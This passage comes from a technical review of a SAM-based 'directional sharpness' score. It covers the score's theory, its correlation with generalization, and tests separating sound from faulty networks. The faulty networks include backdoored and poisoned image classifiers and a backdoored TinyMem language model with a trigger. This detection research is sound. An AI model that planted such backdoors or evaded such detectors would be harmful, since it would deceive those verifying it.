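No probe could check that condition, because a probe takes ten measurements from one starting point, and any ten finite numbers have a ceiling. The theorem also concerns averages over all possible mini-batches, whereas a probe uses one random sequence. If a model were unstable and its loss grew by 5% per step, the loss would rise by 55% over the probe's nine updates, and ordinary differences between batches of 16 images could easily hide that rise.

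The theorem relates sharpness to stability under SAM, not to performance on new data. The link from stability to generalization comes from other evidence, mainly the observation that networks trained with SAM tend to do better on test sets.

### How well the assumptions fit

Under the same three assumptions, Zhou and colleagues proved that SAM's expected loss shrinks exponentially towards zero if η and ρ are small enough. Every minimum is then SAM-stable, however steep, and part (b) of Theorem 1 never applies. The probe's step size is small, but its radius of 0.05 is much too large for this result to apply. The result does confirm that the same minimum can be stable at one setting of η and ρ and unstable at another.

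The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition suits squared loss much better than the cross-entropy loss of image classifiers. For a very confident classifier, the ratio of squared slope to loss can be arbitrarily close to zero, so no fixed μ works. The lower half of the lemma then fails, but Theorem 1 is unaffected because its proof uses only the upper half. A bigger problem is that cross-entropy approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, so a classifier may have no minimum w* to which the definition of stability can apply.

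The lemma is stated for SAM sharpness, but the default score uses ASAM sharpness. Tan and colleagues extend it to ASAM by assuming that no weight exceeds M in size and by using the small constant that ASAM adds to each weight's size. If M is 1 and the constant is 0.01, the lower bound falls by a factor of 10,000 while the upper bound stays the same. The extension is valid, but its bounds are then so loose that they barely relate sharpness to the loss.

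The definition of stability has a subtler problem. Zhou and colleagues proved their escape results for a simplified SAM whose uphill move shrinks with the gradient. In practice, and in the probe, the uphill move always has length ρ. In *Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima*, Si and Yun (2023) showed that SAM with a fixed ρ can stall at a distance from the minimum that depends on ρ. They warn that intuitions from one version may not carry over to the other.

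They illustrate the difference with the function (xy − 1)², which is the loss of the toy network in the earlier sections. The simplified SAM stops at a nearby minimum, much as gradient descent does. The practical version keeps moving along the curve of minima towards the flattest one, (1, 1). As in the tanh example, all these minima represent the same function, so moving between them changes the flatness but not the generalization gap.

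If ρ is fixed, the definition taken literally makes every curved minimum unstable, and Theorem 1(a) has nothing to apply to. To see why, suppose SAM starts at a tiny distance δ from the bottom of a parabola with curvature a. It moves uphill to δ + ρ, computes the slope there, a(δ + ρ), and takes a downhill step of ηa(δ + ρ) from where it started. However small δ is, SAM lands about ηaρ from the bottom on the other side. The loss therefore rises by a factor of roughly (ηaρ/δ)², which grows without limit as δ shrinks, so no constant C can bound it.

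The practical effect is tiny at the probe's settings. With a curvature of 24, which Foret and colleagues measured in a network trained without SAM, the practical version of SAM would settle about 0.0001 from the bottom, where the loss is below 0.0000002. A definition that tolerated a small fixed amount of loss would fix the problem. But the stability theory and the probe use different versions of SAM, and Theorem 1 as written applies only to the simplified one.

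### The default score removes the growth

The largest gap is between Theorem 1 and the formula for the score. In the theorem, instability appears as exponential growth in s_t², but the default score uses s_t² divided by the batch loss. By the lemma, the average squared sharpness stays between two fixed multiples of the loss at both stable and unstable minima. If SAM is escaping a minimum, the loss and the squared sharpness grow together, so the division cancels most of the growth.

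The two-weight network shows this clearly. With u = 2, SAM multiplies v by −1.20 at each step. While v is small, the loss and the squared sharpness each grow by a factor of about 1.45 per step, and their ratio stays at 2ρ²a. All ten logarithms are therefore equal, and the score is 0, the best possible value, even though the model is leaving its minimum exponentially fast. Without the division, the same ten steps would give a score of about 1.1.

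The same reasoning applies to individual batches. If the loss on every batch is smooth and never negative, the squared batch gradient is at most 2L_s times the batch loss, where L_s is now the largest curvature of any batch loss. The ratio s_t²/L_t therefore cannot exceed 2ρ²L_s, however unstable the model is. Once the ratio is near this limit, only drops can add much to its spread. It drops when a batch's gradient is very small relative to its loss, which for a classifier happens mainly on batches it has fitted almost perfectly.

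Tan and colleagues chose the division on empirical grounds and do not claim that it follows from the theorem. Theorem 1 therefore supports a score they did not adopt, based on the growth of s_t² over a longer probe with larger steps.

### Agreement between training examples

The disagreement argument doesn't depend on the weights moving. It assumes that a model generalizes when its training examples agree, meaning that their gradients point in similar directions. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, explain why this might be so. Each training step follows the average of the examples' gradients. Where many gradients point in the same direction, they add up and the weights move a long way. Removing any one example would barely affect this movement, and a standard result in learning theory links this kind of insensitivity to good generalization.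 If every example's gradient points in a different direction, the network is learning the examples case by case, and what it learns from one doesn't help with another.

Tan and colleagues measure agreement by gradient coherence, which is the squared norm of the average gradient divided by the average squared norm of the individual gradients:

c = ‖g‖² / G, where G = (1/N) Σ ‖g_i‖²

It equals 1 if all the gradients are identical, and 0 if they cancel exactly. If they all have the same length and are at right angles to each other, it equals 1/N.

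Chatterjee and Zielinski fit a linear model with six weights to two datasets of four training examples each. Every example has one feature that no other example shares. The sixth feature predicts all the labels in the "real" dataset and is always zero in the "random" one. Gradient descent from zero weights fits both datasets perfectly, but only the model trained on the real dataset does well on a held-out example. Throughout training, coherence is 0.625 on the real dataset and 0.25, or 1/N, on the random one.

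Wrong labels should reduce coherence in the same way. *Coherent Gradients* (2020), an earlier paper by Chatterjee, predicts that as the share of wrong labels grows, the examples become more dissimilar and their gradients less aligned. Tan and colleagues generalize from this kind of evidence and assume that a training deviation produces a model with low training loss, a small full gradient and low coherence. In support, they cite findings that backdoored training images produce more scattered gradients inside the network and that memorized examples have unusually high curvature. They do not report the coherence of their own sound and faulty models.

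### Why small batches reveal disagreement

Theorem 2 compares sharpness on the full dataset, S = ρ‖g‖, with sharpness s on a random batch:

E[s²] − S² = ρ² · (N − B)/(B(N − 1)) · G · (1 − c)

The theorem follows from the textbook formula for the variance of an average. The individual gradients have variance G − ‖g‖², which is G(1 − c). Averaging B of them divides the variance by B, and the factor (N − B)/(N − 1) corrects for drawing without replacement. The batch gradient's average squared norm is therefore ‖g‖² plus this reduced variance, and multiplying by ρ² gives the result. When B is much smaller than N and coherence is low, the right-hand side is close to ρ²G/B.

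Suppose that 1% of a model's training examples have gradients of norm 10, in opposing pairs, and the rest have zero gradients. The average gradient is then zero, and so is the sharpness on the full dataset. G is 0.01 × 100 = 1. With B = 16 and ρ = 0.05, the root-mean-square sharpness on a batch is 0.05 × √(1/16) = 0.0125, so measuring sharpness on batches detects the large gradients that a static measure would miss.

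The average comes from a minority of the batches. About 85% contain no affected example and have a sharpness of exactly zero. Most of the others contain one, which gives a sharpness of 0.031. As in the earlier estimate for rare problems, a 40-example probe would usually include no affected examples. Theorem 2 concerns the average over all batches, but a certificate may be based on five or ten of them.

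### Sound models can have zero coherence

Theorem 2 is an identity, so it holds for any model, sound or faulty. The argument works only if faulty models have lower coherence or larger individual gradients than sound ones. Low coherence is a poor way to tell them apart, because at an exact minimum the average gradient is zero, which makes coherence zero too, or undefined if every individual gradient is zero.

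Even a simple model that generalizes well can have a coherence of 0. For example, we can estimate a length from 10,000 noisy measurements by choosing the number w that minimizes the average of ½(w − y)² over the measurements y. The solution is their mean, which generalizes very well. Each measurement contributes a gradient of w − y, and these gradients sum to zero at the mean, so coherence is 0.

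Tan and colleagues assume both a small full gradient and low coherence, but the first nearly guarantees the second in any model that hasn't fitted each example perfectly. Theorem 2 therefore depends mainly on G, the average squared size of the individual gradients. There is some reason to expect G to be informative. The theorem's right-hand side is ρ² times the variance of the mini-batch gradient, and that variance is essentially the measure that tracked the generalization gap in Jiang and colleagues' networks. Chatterjee and Zielinski also note that gradients become negligible for examples a network has already fitted. They expect overfitting to follow, because a few hard examples then dominate the average. A large G late in training could be a sign of such examples, but also of noisy training data or of training that stopped early.

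### Coherence and stability under SAM

Tan and colleagues cite *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (Chang and Khanna, 2025) to connect coherence with the probe's movement. Chang and Khanna found that minima whose examples agree more are stable over a wider range of settings, and that SAM's stability condition is stricter than SGD's. If faulty models have low coherence, SAM should therefore destabilize them first.

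Chang and Khanna's best evidence for a moving test is a task where static sharpness cannot distinguish between the solutions. The inputs are lists of +1s and −1s, and the label is the product of the first two entries. A network can solve this with hidden units that each respond to one pattern of the first two entries, or with more units that respond to longer patterns. If it uses C entries, it needs 2^C units, and each unit responds to about n/2^C of the n training examples, so going from C = 2 to C = 5 reduces the number of examples per unit by a factor of 8. Chang and Khanna scaled these networks to have the same total curvature, but the simpler ones were still more stable because more examples share each unit.

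However, all these networks give the right answer for every possible input, including the complicated ones, so they generalize equally well despite the difference in stability that static sharpness doesn't capture. A separate theorem is more relevant to the score. Under its definition, a two-layer network memorizes its data if every training example activates a hidden unit of its own. The theorem states that these are exactly the networks whose examples have no curvature in common.

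"Coherence" also means something else in this work. Chang and Khanna measure it by comparing the Hessians of individual examples, while Tan and colleagues compare gradients. In the length-measuring example, every measurement has the same curvature, so the examples agree completely by the Hessian measure and not at all by the gradient measure. A theorem about one kind of coherence therefore doesn't apply to the other without further argument.

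Chang and Khanna also trained two-layer networks with SGD and with SAM. The SGD network scored 134 on their coherence measure, compared with 90 for SAM with ρ = 0.05 and 66 with ρ = 0.1. SAM is associated with better generalization, yet it produced the less coherent networks. They explain that SAM reduces the curvature so much that the network can be stable with less coherence, which is consistent with their theory.

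### Level and fluctuation

Even if faulty models do have larger mini-batch sharpness, the default score may not reflect it. Theorem 2 concerns the level of s², but the score measures only how much s²/L varies between steps, and s² can be large while s²/L stays constant.

Suppose the two tiny datasets are split into batches of two examples, and all the examples still have the same error, r. On the random dataset, every batch has a loss of r²/2 and a squared sharpness of ρ²r²/2, so the ratio is always ρ². On the real dataset, the loss is the same and the squared sharpness is three times as high, so the ratio is always 3ρ². The ratio doesn't vary between batches on either dataset, so directional sharpness is zero apart from the negligible effect of the updates, and the score can't distinguish the model that is memorizing from the one that is learning a rule. If the score used the level of the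 ratio instead, it would rate the memorizing model as better.

The score responds to disagreement that affects only some batches. Suppose that the ratio is 10,000 times as high on affected batches as on the rest, and that the probe takes ten steps. One affected batch gives a score of 2.9, and five give 4.9. If all ten are affected equally, the score is zero. A fault that touches a small part of the training data could therefore stand out more than one that touches all of it. This may make the score suitable for detecting backdoors and scattered wrong labels, which leave most examples sound. Neither theorem covers this effect, so experiments are needed to show whether it happens in real networks.

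### What the SAM steps contribute

Tan and colleagues suggest that repeating the measurement over T steps amplifies the one-step gap in Theorem 2, because incoherent models are more likely to fluctuate or escape. At the default settings the weights barely move, so little amplification is possible. If the gradients used in the updates have a norm of about 1, the total movement is at most 0.001. With a curvature of 24, this changes the gradient by at most 0.024, which would change log s_t² by about 0.05 for a batch whose gradient has a norm of 1. If the batch loss is around 0.01, its logarithm might change by another 0.1. The SAM and SGD networks' scores of 1.123 and 5.711 are far larger. The estimate is rough because individual batches can have higher curvature than the full dataset, but it would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more for movement to explain most of the score.

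The missing test, a probe without the updates, could distinguish between the two arguments. If the stability argument explains why directional sharpness works, this frozen version should predict generalization much less well than the original. If uneven disagreement between examples explains it, the frozen version should do about as well.

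## How well the score predicts generalization

Neither theorem covers the default score, so the evidence for it comes from experiments. Researchers usually test a generalization measure by training many networks with different settings, computing the measure for each, and checking whether networks with higher values have larger generalization gaps. The result depends a lot on which networks they include and how they summarize the comparison.

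### Comparing two rankings

A measure that correctly orders networks by generalization gap can be useful even if it isn't proportional to the gap. Researchers therefore use rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the values, so a few extreme values can't dominate the result.

Kendall's τ compares every pair of networks. A pair is concordant if the network with the higher score also has the larger gap, and discordant if it has the smaller one. The coefficient is

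τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 if the two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. A τ of 0.7 means that 85% of the pairs are in the right order.

Spearman's ρ (unrelated to SAM's radius, also written ρ) is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. For n networks without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a network's two ranks. Because d is squared, large misplacements lower ρ disproportionately. Suppose a measure ranks four networks but swaps the best two with each other and the worst two with each other. Then τ is 0.33 and ρ is 0.6. If it instead puts the best network third and keeps the others in order, τ is still 0.33, but ρ drops to 0.4.

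Both coefficients can be high even if a measure only tracks one training setting, such as depth. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang and colleagues imagine a measure that identifies a network's depth perfectly and guesses at random between networks of equal depth. On their networks, it would get a τ of 0.362. They therefore propose the granulated Kendall coefficient, Ψ, which compares networks that differ in only one setting. To test the learning rate, for example, they group networks that share every other setting, compute τ within each group and average the results. They repeat this for each setting and average across settings. The depth measure is informative for only one of their seven settings, so its Ψ is 0.11.

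Ψ controls for the settings it holds fixed, but not for the one it varies. If a larger learning rate lowers both the score and the gap, the two will agree even if the score doesn't reflect why the gap fell. To address this, Jiang and colleagues proposed a further test, of conditional independence, which roughly checks whether a measure still carries information about the gap once the settings are known. Tan and colleagues report Ψ but not this test.

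### The 1,152 networks

Tan and colleagues trained VGG networks with 13, 16 and 19 layers on CIFAR-10, and a WideResNet, a 28-layer network with shortcut connections between layers, on CIFAR-100. For each of these four architectures they varied five settings:

- the optimizer: SGD, Adam, SAM or ASAM
- the learning rate (the step size): four values from 0.01 to 0.1, or from 0.0001 to 0.001 for Adam
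- the weight decay, a penalty on large weights: 0.00005 or 0.0001
- the mini-batch size: 32, 64 or 128
- the dropout rate, the share of units that training switches off at random: 0, 0.25 or 0.5

They stopped training when the loss, estimated on 100 mini-batches, reached 0.01, and discarded any network that did not reach this within 200 epochs. They compared directional sharpness with worst-case sharpness and two versions of static ASAM sharpness. The last column below converts τ into the share of pairs in the right order.

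| Measure | Spearman's ρ | Kendall's τ | Granulated Ψ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directional sharpness, B = 16, T = 5 | 0.902 | 0.702 | 0.694 | 85% |
| Directional sharpness, B = 8, T = 5 | 0.811 | 0.712 | 0.676 | 86% |
| Static ASAM sharpness, first version | 0.581 | 0.264 | 0.194 | 63% |
| Static ASAM sharpness, second version | 0.639 | 0.433 | 0.411 | 72% |
| Worst-case sharpness, full training set | 0.601 | 0.577 | 0.552 | 79% |

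The paper reports a collection of 1,152 models, which is exactly the number of possible combinations of settings (4 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 3). Either every run converged, or 1,152 is the number of planned runs and the correlations come from fewer networks. Some runs seem likely to have failed, because heavy dropout and SAM both make it harder to reach a very low training loss. The missing networks would then mostly be ones that combined the two.

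Training every network to the same loss, 0.01, prevents a measure from doing well merely by reflecting how far each network's training had gone. It also limits what the study can show about certification, since a provider's network may have a training loss well above or below 0.01. Part of the score reflects how confidently a classifier fits its training images, and the study doesn't show how the score ranks networks that differ in that confidence.

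With the training loss nearly constant, ranking networks by their gap is almost the same as ranking them by test loss, which can differ from ranking them by accuracy. Suppose two networks each misclassify 10% of the test images and are certain of the right answer on the rest. If the first gives the correct class a probability of 0.1 on the images it misclassifies, its test loss is 0.23. If the second gives it 0.001, its test loss is 0.69. A measure of overconfidence would rank these two correctly by gap even though they make the same number of mistakes. Jiang and colleagues defined the gap by error rates instead, so their coefficients are not directly comparable with Tan and colleagues'.

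### Reading the coefficients

Directional sharpness scores higher than the static measures on all three coefficients, but its lead over worst-case sharpness is smaller than it appears from Spearman's ρ. It puts about 85% of pairs in the right order, compared with 79% for worst-case sharpness. Worst-case sharpness has a τ of 0.577, which would correspond to a ρ of about 0.77 if the data were normally distributed, but its ρ is only 0.601. It probably orders most pairs correctly and ranks a minority of networks very far from their proper place. The order of the baselines also depends on the coefficient, since the second version of ASAM sharpness scores higher than worst-case sharpness on ρ but lower on τ and Ψ.

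The same comparison suggests a weakness in the smallest probe. With B = 8, directional sharpness has a slightly higher τ than with B = 16 but a clearly lower ρ, so it makes about as many mistakes, but some of them are worse. A probe of 40 images may sometimes contain none of a network's problem examples, which would explain the worse mistakes.

Longer probes did not help. Tan and colleagues also report τ for ten steps, and it lies between 0.691 and 0.712 for all four combinations of batch size and probe length. Going from five steps to ten raised τ by 0.006 with B = 16 and lowered it by 0.021 with B = 8. If the movement of the weights mattered much, doubling the number of steps should have made a visible difference. This result fits the suspicion that the probe would work about as well without its updates, but confirming that would require running the probe without them.

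Doubling the number of steps should also have reduced the sampling error, which for a five-step score is about 35% by the earlier estimate. The reported Ψ is surprisingly high for a score this noisy. With independent errors of that size, a score can correctly order 85% of the pairs that differ in one setting only if changing one setting typically alters the score by about two-thirds. Halving the weight decay is unlikely to do that. Using the same seed for every network could explain the high Ψ, because all the CIFAR-10 networks would then be scored on the same images and much of the error would cancel when comparing them. Tan and colleagues don't say whether they did this. If they did, the reported accuracy would apply only to comparisons that share a seed.

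The baselines leave out some natural competitors, such as the variance of mini-batch gradients. This variance predicted the gap for every setting in Jiang and colleagues' study, and it also takes little compute and doesn't need SAM steps. Comparing the two would show whether the probe adds anything to a simpler mini-batch statistic.

Tuning is another common problem in these studies. Kwon and colleagues tested sharpness on networks from 625 combinations of batch size, learning rate, weight decay and dropout, keeping those with training accuracy above 99%. For each kind of sharpness, they searched for the radius that correlated best with the gap. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025), which proposes another sharpness measure, chooses the radius for its SAM and ASAM baselines in the same way. This shows each measure at its best, but a verifier has to fix the radius without knowing the gaps. The problem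 affects directional sharpness less because the radius mostly cancels. Still, Tan and colleagues chose the ratio of squared sharpness to loss partly because it correlated slightly better, and they don't mention using separate networks for that choice.

### Does the score detect SAM?

Half of the networks in the grid were trained with SAM or ASAM, which usually reduces the gap. The probe takes SAM steps and measures ASAM sharpness, so the score might do well simply because it separates networks trained with this kind of perturbation from the rest.

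Suppose a measure recognizes SAM and ASAM training perfectly and otherwise guesses, and networks trained with SAM or ASAM always have smaller generalization gaps than those trained with SGD or Adam. Half of all pairs contain one network of each kind, so the measure would get a τ of 0.50, not far below that of worst-case sharpness. But its Ψ would be only 0.11, because it is useless for five of the six settings, and for the sixth, the optimizer, it can't distinguish SGD from Adam or SAM from ASAM.

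The reported Ψ of 0.694 is much too high for this to be the whole explanation. If directional sharpness ordered the optimizers perfectly, the other five settings would have to average 0.63, which means ordering 82% of those pairs correctly. Ψ is also too high for directional sharpness to be only telling the two datasets apart. Every WideResNet was trained on CIFAR-100, where generalization gaps are usually larger, so a measure that only distinguished the datasets might reach a τ of 0.38, but its Ψ would be 0.08. Even if directional sharpness were perfect on both optimizer and architecture, the remaining four settings would have to average 0.54.

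These figures assume that Tan and colleagues averaged over all six settings. The comparison between Adam and SGD also doesn't isolate the effect of the optimizer, because the Adam networks were trained with different learning rates from the SGD networks.

We can't tell from Ψ how large the optimizer's share is, but one pair of networks suggests it could be considerable. Tan and colleagues trained two VGG-16 networks for 150 epochs, one with SGD and one with SAM. The SGD network's gap was a third larger (0.273 compared with 0.205), but its score was five times as high. Directional sharpness still ranked the two correctly, whereas static ASAM sharpness did not (0.170 for SGD and 0.195 for SAM). But if the optimizer generally affects the score much more than the gap, a threshold would partly sort networks by optimizer, and a mediocre SAM network could pass while a better SGD network failed.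 Computing τ among only the 288 SGD networks in the full grid would test this directly, but Tan and colleagues report neither that figure nor the separate coefficients that make up Ψ.

There is also some doubt about whether SAM works by finding flat regions. *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs* (2023) studies a variant that applies SAM's uphill move only to a network's normalization layers. This variant produces much sharper networks than ordinary SAM but keeps SAM's generalization benefit. These networks would be a good test for directional sharpness because they separate SAM's effect on generalization from its effect on flatness.

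### Failures that averages hide

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that measures should be judged by their worst case across conditions rather than by their average, because a theory of generalization should hold in all the conditions it claims to cover. The researchers trained thousands of networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, varying width, depth, learning rate and training set size. They then tested whether each of 24 measures correctly predicted which experiment in a pair had the larger generalization error, using more than 1.6 million pairs.

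Every measure, including those with good averages, was wrong 100% of the time for some change in the settings. Most measures predicted the effect of changing the training set size well, but none reliably predicted the effect of changing width or depth. Some measures based on flatness still worked well across many of the conditions. For changes in the learning rate, measures based on the size of the weights worked best.

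*Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) found similar results outside the usual benchmarks. Flatness measures that account for the size of each weight correlated best with generalization overall, but many of the measures tested failed completely on at least one comparison between groups of networks.

Ψ is an average, so the objection applies to directional sharpness too. A Ψ of 0.694 is compatible with a correlation of zero for one of the six settings if the other five average 0.83, or even with a strongly reversed ranking for one setting if the score is nearly perfect on the rest. That may well not have happened, but the published figures can't rule it out. This matters more for a certificate than for a scientific theory, since the provider chooses the settings and could look for ones where the score overstates how well the model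 generalizes.

Dziugaite and colleagues also explain how a measure can predict good generalization without causing it. Multiplying all of a linear classifier's weights by a positive constant doesn't move the boundary it draws between two classes, so its error rate doesn't depend on the size of its weights. But under a standard training rule that picks the smallest weights whose outputs separate the data by a fixed margin, small weights indicate a wide gap between the boundary and the nearest data points, and hence a low error. This connection comes from the training rule, and rescaling the weights afterwards breaks it. ASAM sharpness is unaffected by this kind of rescaling between layers, but a correlation found among honestly trained networks may still disappear once someone intervenes.

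### Transformers and larger datasets

The most direct challenge comes from Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. They note that most of the favourable evidence came from small datasets such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and that little was known about transformers, the architecture behind modern language models and many image models. They tested several measures closely related to ASAM sharpness.

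In one test, Andriushchenko and colleagues compared 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The networks differed in weight decay, dropout and how heavily the images were altered during training. The rank correlation between worst-case sharpness and test error was close to zero or even negative. This should have been an easier test than Tan and colleagues' grid, because all the networks had the same architecture and training examples. Andriushchenko and colleagues also tried dividing each network's outputs by their spread, so that a network couldn't look flatter just by being more confident, but they still found no useful correlation.

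They also tested two pretrained models after further training on a specific task: CLIP, which links images with text, and BERT, an early language model. Across the whole study, sharpness correlated better with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalization. A higher learning rate went with better generalization in some setups and worse in others, so the link between sharpness and generalization also changed direction. Ψ can't remove this kind of confounding. If the learning rate drives both the score and the gap on CIFAR-10, Tan and colleagues' grid would show an excellent correlation that might reverse in other setups.

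Andriushchenko and colleagues distinguish a strong hypothesis, that sharpness and generalization are highly correlated, from a weak one, that the flattest models generalize well even if some sharp ones do too. A certificate needs only the weak hypothesis, because wrongly rejecting a good model is a nuisance, but accepting a bad one defeats the certificate's purpose. Where the correlation is clearly negative, even the weak hypothesis is doubtful, because the flattest models tend to be among the worst. They found negative correlations in several setups when they tested models on data from a different source than the training data.

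*In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (Abdollahpoorrostam, 2024) found the same reversal in nine versions of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet. The flatter versions consistently did worse on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs. The sharpness of individual layers was more informative. Unexpectedly, poor performance tended to coincide with a layer whose sharpness was close to zero. The study covered few models and measured sharpness on the ImageNet-A images instead of the training data, so it is weak evidence about a score that uses only training examples. But it does suggest that a single number for a whole network can miss differences between layers that help predict generalization.

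None of these studies tested directional sharpness. They measured the level of sharpness, which directional sharpness ignores, so it could work where static sharpness fails. Tan and colleagues tried directional sharpness on small language models, but only to tell faulty models from sound ones, and their correlation study included no transformers.

### The state of the dispute

Both sides can be right if the link between sharpness and generalization depends on the data. Petzka and colleagues' proof requires that labels rarely change close to a training example. They consider this reasonable for image classification and suggest that it explains the correlations researchers find there. Their analysis also assumes that each input has one correct label. Andriushchenko and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion by studying a simple model in which they knew what caused good generalization. The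 right definition of sharpness depended heavily on the data, and they did not know how to choose it for realistic data.

Work from 2025 and 2026 hasn't settled how well sharpness predicts generalization. *Rényi Sharpness* reports that its new measure correlates strongly with generalization. Some researchers use sharpness to train language models without relying on it as a predictor. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, apply SAM to a model's output scores while training it on human preferences, to stop the probability of preferred answers from falling by accident. Even if this works, it wouldn't show that a flat language model generalizes better than a sharp one.

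Because many widely used measures correlate only weakly with generalization on their own, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen pairs in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, each combining a sharpness measure with a measure of model complexity. Suitable pairs explained generalization well in a range of settings, but the results depended substantially on the size of the weight perturbation, and some failures remained. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better measurements would fix those failures or whether another factor is missing.

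Directional sharpness might be one of the better predictors of generalization, but Tan and colleagues tested its correlation with generalization only for convolutional image classifiers on the CIFAR datasets, where older sharpness measures already do fairly well. The 56 vision transformers would be a harder test and would require no new training.

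## Telling faulty models from sound ones

The networks in the correlation study all came from ordinary training on correct data. A certificate also has to work when training went wrong but the model's accuracy looks normal. To test this, Tan and colleagues compared pairs of networks, one sound and one with a known fault, that had almost the same observed accuracy (the accuracy a verifier would naturally check). They computed directional sharpness and static ASAM sharpness for both networks on the clean training set, then divided the sound network's value by the faulty one's. A benign/faulty ratio of 1 means the measure can't separate the two networks, and a ratio of 0.1 means the faulty network scored ten times as high.

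A badly trained network that keeps misclassifying one kind of input can look much like a network with a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that false positives were a major problem throughout a US intelligence research programme that tested backdoor detectors for several years. Matching the accuracy of the models in each pair is a sensible precaution because it avoids the crudest cases of mistaking poor training for a backdoor.

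### The pairs

Most of the tests use VGG-16 networks and CIFAR-10. In the wrong-label test, the faulty network trained on data with a random 10% of the labels wrong. In the shortcut test, half of the faulty network's training images had a small square in the top left corner whose colour indicated the class. In both tests, Tan and colleagues stopped training each network once it classified 90% of its own training data correctly. In the backdoor test, both networks trained for 200 epochs, and 1% of the faulty network's training images carried a trigger. The fourth test used the hand-picked test set of 100 images, and the faulty network again trained with 10% of its labels wrong.

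An appendix adds lower rates of wrong labels, a backdoor in a ResNet-18, and a poisoning method that applies SAM-style weight changes while designing the poisoned images. These changes are meant to make the backdoor survive differences in how the victim trains the network.

The appendix also includes two pairs of small language models. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) introduced TinyMem, a set of GPT-2-style networks for studying memorization. The version that Tan and colleagues used has 814,000 weights and a vocabulary of 14 symbols, mostly digits. It learns number sequences rather than text, in which each number is a fixed multiple of the one before (or the remainder, once the numbers get large). One faulty model was trained on data in which some sequences contained random errors, and it reproduced 37.4% of these sequences exactly. In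 the other faulty model's data, a single symbol repeated for the rest of the sequence after a trigger number, and the model did the same 99.3% of the time. Both faulty models' accuracy was within half a percentage point of the sound models' 97.4%.

| Fault | Network | Directional ratio | Static ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% wrong labels | VGG-16 | 0.177 | 0.991 |
| Coloured square | VGG-16 | 0.084 | 0.963 |
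| Backdoor, 1% of images | VGG-16 | 0.061 | 0.587 |
| 10% wrong labels, 100-image test set | VGG-16 | 0.289 | 0.560 |
| 1% wrong labels | VGG-16 | 0.122 | 0.676 |
| 2.5% wrong labels | VGG-16 | 0.086 | 0.833 |
| 5% wrong labels | VGG-16 | 0.079 | 0.546 |
| 7.5% wrong labels | VGG-16 | 0.081 | 0.418 |
| Backdoor, 1% of images | ResNet-18 | 0.253 | 0.972 |
| Sharpness-aware poisoning, 1% of images | ResNet-18 | 0.016 | 0.217 |
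| Memorized errors | TinyMem | 0.083 | 0.664 |
| Backdoor | TinyMem | 0.053 | 0.630 |

Directional sharpness has the lower ratio in every row and in a further pair that concerns rounding the weights. But the ratios don't follow the severity of the fault. A network with 1% wrong labels stands out more than either network with 10%.

### How much a ratio means

The ratio for static sharpness is also below 1 in every row, so it too gave the faulty network the worse value each time. Random guessing would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of doing this across twelve independent pairs. The two measures therefore disagree on the size of the difference, which is hard to interpret without knowing how much each measure varies among sound networks. A static sharpness ratio of 0.963 would be a strong signal if that measure varied by only 1% among sound networks, while a directional sharpness ratio of 0.2 would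 be a weak one if that measure varied fivefold.

The ratio also depends on how the measure is expressed. Squaring a measure leaves the ranking of networks unchanged but squares every ratio. Raising static sharpness to the fifth power would add no information, but it would give a ratio of 0.07 for the VGG-16 backdoor pair, close to the 0.061 for directional sharpness.

Tan and colleagues report a single ratio for each test, without repeat runs or error bars. By the earlier estimate, a ten-step score has a sampling error of about 24%, so the ratio of two such scores has an error of about 33%. With other mini-batches, the ratio of 0.177 could easily have been anywhere between 0.09 and 0.34. That range is still well below 1, but it is wide enough to make the differences between most rows meaningless. The range also excludes variation between training runs, which could be larger. Abad, Krček and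 colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 defences against backdoors and ran some of them ten times against the same attack. For more than half of the defences they ran repeatedly, the attack's success rate varied considerably from run to run.

Backdoor researchers usually test a detector on many networks. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), which is typical of this work, reports the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned network gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The programme that Reese and colleagues describe produced 19,264 networks for such tests, about half of them with backdoors. Tan and colleagues could have begun this kind of testing without training new networks, because they already had scores for the sound networks in their correlation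 study. The spread of those scores would show how often a sound network scores as badly as a faulty one.

### SAM against SGD

One comparison, between the two earlier VGG-16 networks with clean data, suggests that this could happen often. The SAM network generalized better and scored 1.123, against 5.711 for the SGD network. Tan and colleagues used this pair to represent a hypothetical provider who promises to train a model with SAM but secretly uses SGD, which takes less computation.

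They also followed both measures over the last 50 epochs of training. Directional sharpness separated the networks at every epoch they plotted, while static sharpness got the order wrong at epochs 130, 140 and 150. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to an unlucky draw of mini-batches, although all the measurements come from the same two training runs.

This is a success for the imagined provider but a problem for fault detection, because the ratio of the two networks' scores is 0.197 even though neither has a fault in its data. On the published figures, changing the optimizer affected the score more than putting a backdoor into the ResNet-18 did (a ratio of 0.253), and nearly as much as making a tenth of the labels wrong (0.177). A verifier who sees a high score can't tell whether the provider used bad data or ordinary SGD. If the verifier rejects every network that scores like the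 SGD one, many honest providers will fail.

### Ratios that don't fit the published scores

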